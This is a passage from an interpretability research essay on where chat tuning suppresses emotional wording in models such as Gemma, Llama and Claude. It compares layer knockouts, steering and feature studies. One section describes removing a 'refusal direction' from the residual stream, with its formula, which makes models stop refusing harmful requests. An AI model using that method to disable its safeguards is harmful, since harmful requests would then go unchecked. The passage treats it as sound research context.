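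If one direction is responsible, removing it should bring $R$ close to 1, while removing a random direction should leave $R$ near 0. If a band of layers is responsible, only interventions inside that band should work. If the opening tokens are responsible, removing the signal there should restore about as much as removing it throughout the reply. But if 30 components each lower the word's logit by 0.05, removing any one of them gives an $R$ of about 0.03, and $R$ rises gradually as the researcher removes more.

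Redundancy makes the results harder to interpret. If either of two layers can hold the word's net effect down to 0.5 alone, removing just one gives an $R$ of 0, while removing both gives an $R$ of 1.

Researchers may also see a difference in layers that training didn't change. The residual stream carries each layer's output forward, so tuning only layer 10 can alter activity in every later layer. Soligo and colleagues calmed Gemma by retraining only layers 30 to 35, which shows that retraining a narrow band of layers can be enough, but Google's original post-training may have changed other layers.

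### Changes by depth in Claude and Gemma 2

Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training changed Claude's emotion activations more in the middle-to-late layers than in the early ones. This is only weak evidence that the late layers are responsible, because the residual stream accumulates changes from earlier layers.

Hollowell looked for the same pattern in Gemma 2. At each layer, Hollowell correlated the base model's table of similarities between emotions with the tuned model's table, and subtracted the correlation from 1. These are the averages for each third of the network:

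| Difference between base and tuned | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | .0042 | .0055 | .0075 |
| 9B | .0034 | .0055 | .0073 |
| 27B | .0100 | .0142 | .0213 |
| 27B without its last two layers | .0100 | .0142 | .0043 |

The difference grows with depth at every size, but in the 27B model the late rise comes entirely from the last two layers. The difference is .0056 at layer 43, .0882 at layer 44 and .1755 at layer 45. Without those last two layers, the late third of the model has a smaller difference than the early or middle third.

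Another of Hollowell's measures tracks how well the emotion geometry agrees across the second half of the network. Tuning raised it by .042 in the 27B model, well above the preset floor of .01, and barely changed it in the smaller ones. Hollowell traces the increase to the base 27B model's final layer, which doesn't match the layers before it. A jump just before the unembedding would be a natural place to look for suppression, but this one may be an oddity in the base model. The final-layer emotion vectors point toward emotion words about equally well in the base and tuned versions, so the jump doesn't seem to have cut the connection between them.

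Similarity tables can miss changes in activation, so Hollowell also measured how far tuning shifted each emotion's activation on the neutral dialogues at every layer. The average shift rises and then falls with depth in the 2B model, and falls and then rises in the other two. None of the three shows the steady growth that the geometry suggests.

The pattern of these shifts across layers is more informative than their size. For each model, Hollowell found the best split of the layers into an early and a late group. Within a group, tuning raised and lowered much the same emotions from layer to layer, with correlations of .53 to .65. Between the groups, the correlations were close to zero (−.09 to .14). Claude's layers also fall into two such groups.

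This suggests that tuning made at least two largely separate changes to emotion activity. A single offset carried through the network should have produced similar shifts at all depths, unless the emotion vectors change direction a lot between early and late layers. Hollowell's checks indicate that the separation is real but don't establish exactly where the boundary is. The dialogues were emotionally neutral, so it is unknown whether either change affects emotional replies.

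### A pleasantness axis that fades

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports a pattern in another Gemma model, the 42-layer Gemma-4-E4B, that looks more like suppression at a particular location. It extracted emotion vectors at nearly every layer and measured how well their main axis of variation correlated with human ratings of pleasantness. With one set of stories, the correlation peaked at .83 at layer 16. With another set, it fell to almost zero by layer 18 and recovered only to about .2 in the final layers.

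The main axis is whichever difference between emotions is largest at a given layer, so pleasantness can move to the second or third axis when another difference grows, without any loss of information. Such a shift therefore doesn't show that the model discards emotional information before it writes. The overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly stable, with a similarity of at least .73 between every pair of layers, where 1 means identical geometry. The vectors are also noisier than Hollowell's because they come from nine stories per emotion instead of 1,200.

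The other model in the study, Apertus-8B, shows the opposite pattern. Its main axis is almost unrelated to pleasantness in the first half of the network, but the correlation exceeds .60 by layer 21. Both models are chat-tuned, so chat tuning can't be enough to produce the fade. The study includes no base models, and the difference could just as well come from architecture or pretraining data.

### Removing one layer at a time

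Keeman tested which layers a model needs to name the emotion in a text. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and Keeman set the output of one block at a time to zero. A block counted as critical if this lowered accuracy by more than 20%. These are the numbers of critical blocks for the vignettes that avoid emotion words:

| Model | Layers | Critical attention blocks, base → tuned | Critical feed-forward blocks, base → tuned |
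|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 7 → 12 | 10 → 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 0 → 1 | 2 → 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

In the tuned 1B model, removing the attention block at layer 9 lowered accuracy on the vignettes by 91.7%. When the texts contained emotion words, the same removal lowered accuracy by 52.5%, and no other attention block was critical. Keeman concludes that explicit emotion words offer a shortcut, and that larger models spread the computation across layers so that no single layer is essential.

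Model size clearly has an effect, but part of it may have little to do with emotion. The small Llama has 16 layers and Gemma has 42, so removing one layer probably does more general damage to the small Llama. Running the same knockouts on an unrelated labeling task would measure that difference. The larger models also have almost no critical blocks, which is consistent with redundancy, where any one of a few layers can do the job alone.

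Tuning made both Llama models depend on more blocks and Gemma on fewer, so the table shows no consistent effect. A hard cutoff can also exaggerate differences. A block responsible for a 19% drop in the base model and a 21% drop in the tuned one would be counted only in the tuned model.

These experiments locate the parts of the model needed to recognize an emotion. To locate suppression, a researcher would have to look for a block whose removal makes emotional wording more likely. A network could easily use many layers to recognize emotions but only one to suppress emotional wording.

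### The assistant-persona feature

Presa and de Oliveira came closer to this test. They compared Llama's activity on prompts like "As a language model, I" with its activity on prompts like "I felt the cold", and found one sparse autoencoder feature that strongly favored the first kind. Turning it up made Llama talk more like a corporate assistant. If this feature also suppressed emotional language, turning it down should have increased that language.

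In tests of ten intervention strengths on three prompts, with three samples each, Llama kept saying that it has no feelings. At higher strengths, it began to name the wrong company as its developer and then got stuck repeating itself. The closest equivalent intervention in Gemma also failed to bring out any expression of feelings before the text broke down.

They then turned down the persona feature in Llama while turning up the one for a reverent, grateful voice. Only one of 25 replies described experience at length without first denying it. It began, "I am a consciousness without a body, a mind without a face". Nine replies passed a looser test that also accepted lyrical or autobiographical content after a denial.

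The looser figure is weak evidence about the persona feature. Turning up the reverent voice alone also produced lyrical language after a denial, and Presa and de Oliveira don't report how many of those replies would have passed by the same standard. So only one reply is evidence that the combination does something special.

The researchers give conflicting descriptions of the result, first calling the denial "redundantly supported rather than concentrated" and later describing the persona feature as the single place where it is concentrated. The experiments fit the first description much better. The researchers also found ten other features for different first-person voices in Llama, and the model still wrote coherently when they pushed all eleven down together at moderate strength.

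Even so, the failure doesn't rule out a single location. They intervened at only one layer, about halfway through the model, and later layers could have rebuilt the persona from the prompt. They may also have picked the wrong feature, as they first did with confusion. They call this feature "RLHF-loaded", but they found it by contrasting prompts and never tested a base model, so its link to post-training is an assumption. They also tested denials of feeling, which can be independent of emotional tone.

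### Refusal and toxicity

The best-known case of a single location is refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues took the average difference in a chat model's activity between harmful and harmless requests. This gave them one direction, $\hat{r}$, which they scaled to length 1 and removed from the residual stream:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Without it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

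Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, so many components could have been writing to it. Their result localizes refusal to a direction, but not necessarily to a band of layers.

The same method would be easy to try on emotion by taking the difference between composed and emotional replies to the same messages and removing it from the tuned model. One direction seems less likely to be enough here, because tone depends on more than one choice. A general "composure" direction might explain the even tone but not why a model drops anger and keeps joy.

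Toxicity is a closer match, because it also depends on word choice throughout a text. Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model with DPO to avoid toxic language. They found that training left the neurons that promote toxic words almost unchanged but shifted the activity feeding into them, so that they fired less. This shift could still come from gating of a representation further upstream, such as one for a hostile conversation.

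The effect at first seemed to come from a small group of neurons. Yang and colleagues later found that lower activity in toxic neurons accounts for only a minority of the reduction in toxicity, and that most of it comes from small shifts across many other neurons. DPO also made Gemma's outputs calmer, and emotional language draws on a wider vocabulary than toxic language. If emotion is like toxicity, its suppression should come from many small changes, and removing a few neurons should restore only part of the lost expression.

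### Partisan language in Llama

The strongest claim that tuning cuts a path from representations to words comes from a study of political language. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam trained a probe on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction that separates Republicans from Democrats at layer 18 of the tuned model. Tam then gave both models 84 prompts, such as "Medicare for All would". The base model completed that one with "be a disaster for the American people", while the tuned model described the policy neutrally.

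Scores along the partisan direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model but only from −0.011 to 0.388 in the tuned one, a range less than a quarter as wide. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to find five features for recognizable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. These features fired on some prompts in the base model but on none in the tuned model.

Tam concludes that tuning severed the causal path from partisan representations to the text. But features that stop firing support the "fires less" explanation, because if activation falls to zero, the contribution $a \cdot G$ is zero however strong the path is. The compressed scores also fit this explanation.

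The evidence for a severed path comes from steering. Tam added individual political features to layer 18 of both models on 12 prompts. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the tuned model still described them neutrally. Tam notes that the partisan score moved by the same amount in both models, but it had to, because the shift depends only on the angle between the added vector and the probe.

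A competing signal could explain the difference in the text. Suppose steering adds 2 logits to a partisan word in both models. If the base model gives the word a 10% chance, steering raises that to 45%. If the tuned model puts most of its probability on a neutral opening and gives the same word a 0.01% chance, steering raises that to about 0.07%, and a reader sees no change. To show that the path is weaker, Tam would have had to compare logits.

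Tam's earlier work is also evidence against a severed path. Steering the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts. In the newer experiment, each political feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as the whole direction did at the same strength. Changing the tuned model's stance may just require stronger steering, or steering in a slightly different direction.

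The tuned model's replies start new sentences instead of completing the prompt, which suggests that Tam used the chat format. If Tam read the activity at the end of that format, every prompt ended with the same few tokens, and this alone could have compressed the scores. Tam also warns that scores from the base model have no clear political meaning, because the probe comes from the tuned model.

If both of Tam's main results hold, the change has at least two locations. The political features are already inactive at layer 18, so something at or before that layer suppresses them. The tuned model also resists features added at layer 18, and that resistance must arise in the 14 layers that follow. The same could be true of emotion, but Claude's emotion readings moved further apart after post-training, so the compression, at least, doesn't seem to carry over.

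### Moral judgments and a path that tuning strengthened

Tuning can also do the opposite. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) wrote 100 moral dilemmas based on *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each with one version sympathetic to the person who acted and one that condemned them. They asked the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified, and measured how much the sympathetic version raised the logit of "Yes" relative to "No".

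| Gemma 3 4B | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | .92 | .97 |
| Shift toward "Yes" with sympathetic framing (logits) | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Cosine between the framing and "Yes" minus "No" directions, layer 25 | .04 | .31 |

The base model represented the framing almost as clearly as the tuned model did, but the framing had no measurable effect on its answer. In the tuned model, the framing direction turned toward the direction that separates "Yes" from "No", mainly around layer 25 of 34. Tuning thus made the path from an existing representation to the output much stronger, which is the reverse of gating.

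The path is also fairly concentrated. Konrad and colleagues replaced the output of ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 with each head's average over the dilemmas. The shift toward "Yes" fell by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing ten random heads made almost no difference. They attribute the remaining 41% to smaller contributions elsewhere that they did not locate.

They also found ten heads that work against the framing. Replacing these raised the shift to 14.65. Replacing both groups gave 7.51, exactly what adding their separate effects predicts, so the groups seem to act independently. A search for emotional suppression should look for heads that play a role like the second group's, meaning heads whose removal makes emotional words more likely.

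However, the framing may have had no effect on the base model because the model did not treat the prompt as a question to answer. Direct questions suit chat models, and the results are quite different with a format that suits base models better.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) had seven base models and their tuned versions complete sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They used activation patching, one attention head at a time, between pairs of sentences that call for opposite verdicts. They measured each head's effect by how much patching it changed the verdict, which they scored as the total probability of approving words minus that of disapproving words.

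Moral content already affected the base models' verdicts, and tuning mostly reduced this effect. Summed over all heads, the effect fell by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B, 46% in Qwen2.5 3B and 33% in Llama 3.2 3B. It fell by only 13–14% in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and rose by 13% and 20% in the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. The two studies share no base model, so their results could differ because of the models. Still, these results are a good reason to doubt that base models in general fail to use their moral representations.

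Liga and colleagues also compared how the total effect divides among the heads. Tuning seems to have weakened many heads by a similar proportion. The base and tuned profiles correlated at .87 to .97, so tuning did not work by switching off a few moral heads.

A single change further along could produce the same result. Suppose head $i$ changes the verdict by $k \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is what the head writes and $k$ is how strongly the later layers turn it into a verdict. Each head's share of the total is

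$$\frac{k\,g_i}{\sum_j k\,g_j} = \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j}$$

If tuning halves $k$, every head loses half its effect and each head's share of the total stays the same. The effects would also shrink if the tuned model put more probability on words outside the two lists, such as "complex". An even loss across many components therefore doesn't show that the cause is spread across them.

Both studies concern verdicts, which are narrower than tone. Konrad and colleagues tested something closer to emotion, using pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music, places and weather. The cosine between the pleasant-minus-unpleasant difference and the "Yes" minus "No" direction was only .022 at layer 25 and peaked at .14 at layer 32. Even within one tuned model, ordinary sentiment and moral framing seem to reach the answer at different layers, so results from one can't be assumed to hold for the other,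 and still less for emotional words such as "heartbroken".

### Swapping layers between the two models

A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so researchers could look for the location of any gating by swapping layers. They would put a band of the base model's layers into the tuned model and repeat the paired steering test. If path strength for "heartbroken" is 0.5 in the base model and 0.125 in the tuned one, and swapping in the last ten layers raises it to 0.4, those layers account for

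$$\frac{0.4 - 0.125}{0.5 - 0.125} \approx 73\%$$

of the loss. If no short band restores much but the figure rises steadily as the researchers swap more layers, the change is probably spread through the network.

The reverse swap, which puts the tuned model's last ten layers into the base model, is just as important and should lower the base model's path strength. If it doesn't, the first result may only mean that the base layers could not use some signal from the earlier tuned layers, such as a composure signal that still exists. Researchers should also measure the path for something unemotional, such as a color, because mismatched layers can disturb everything the model writes.

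Gemma 2 would be a good first model to test, since emotion vectors for every layer of the base and tuned models are already public. The first experiment could divide the layers at the boundary between Hollowell's early and late groups. If swapping either group alone restores little and swapping both restores almost everything, the two groups probably suppress emotion redundantly, which single-layer knockouts would not reveal.
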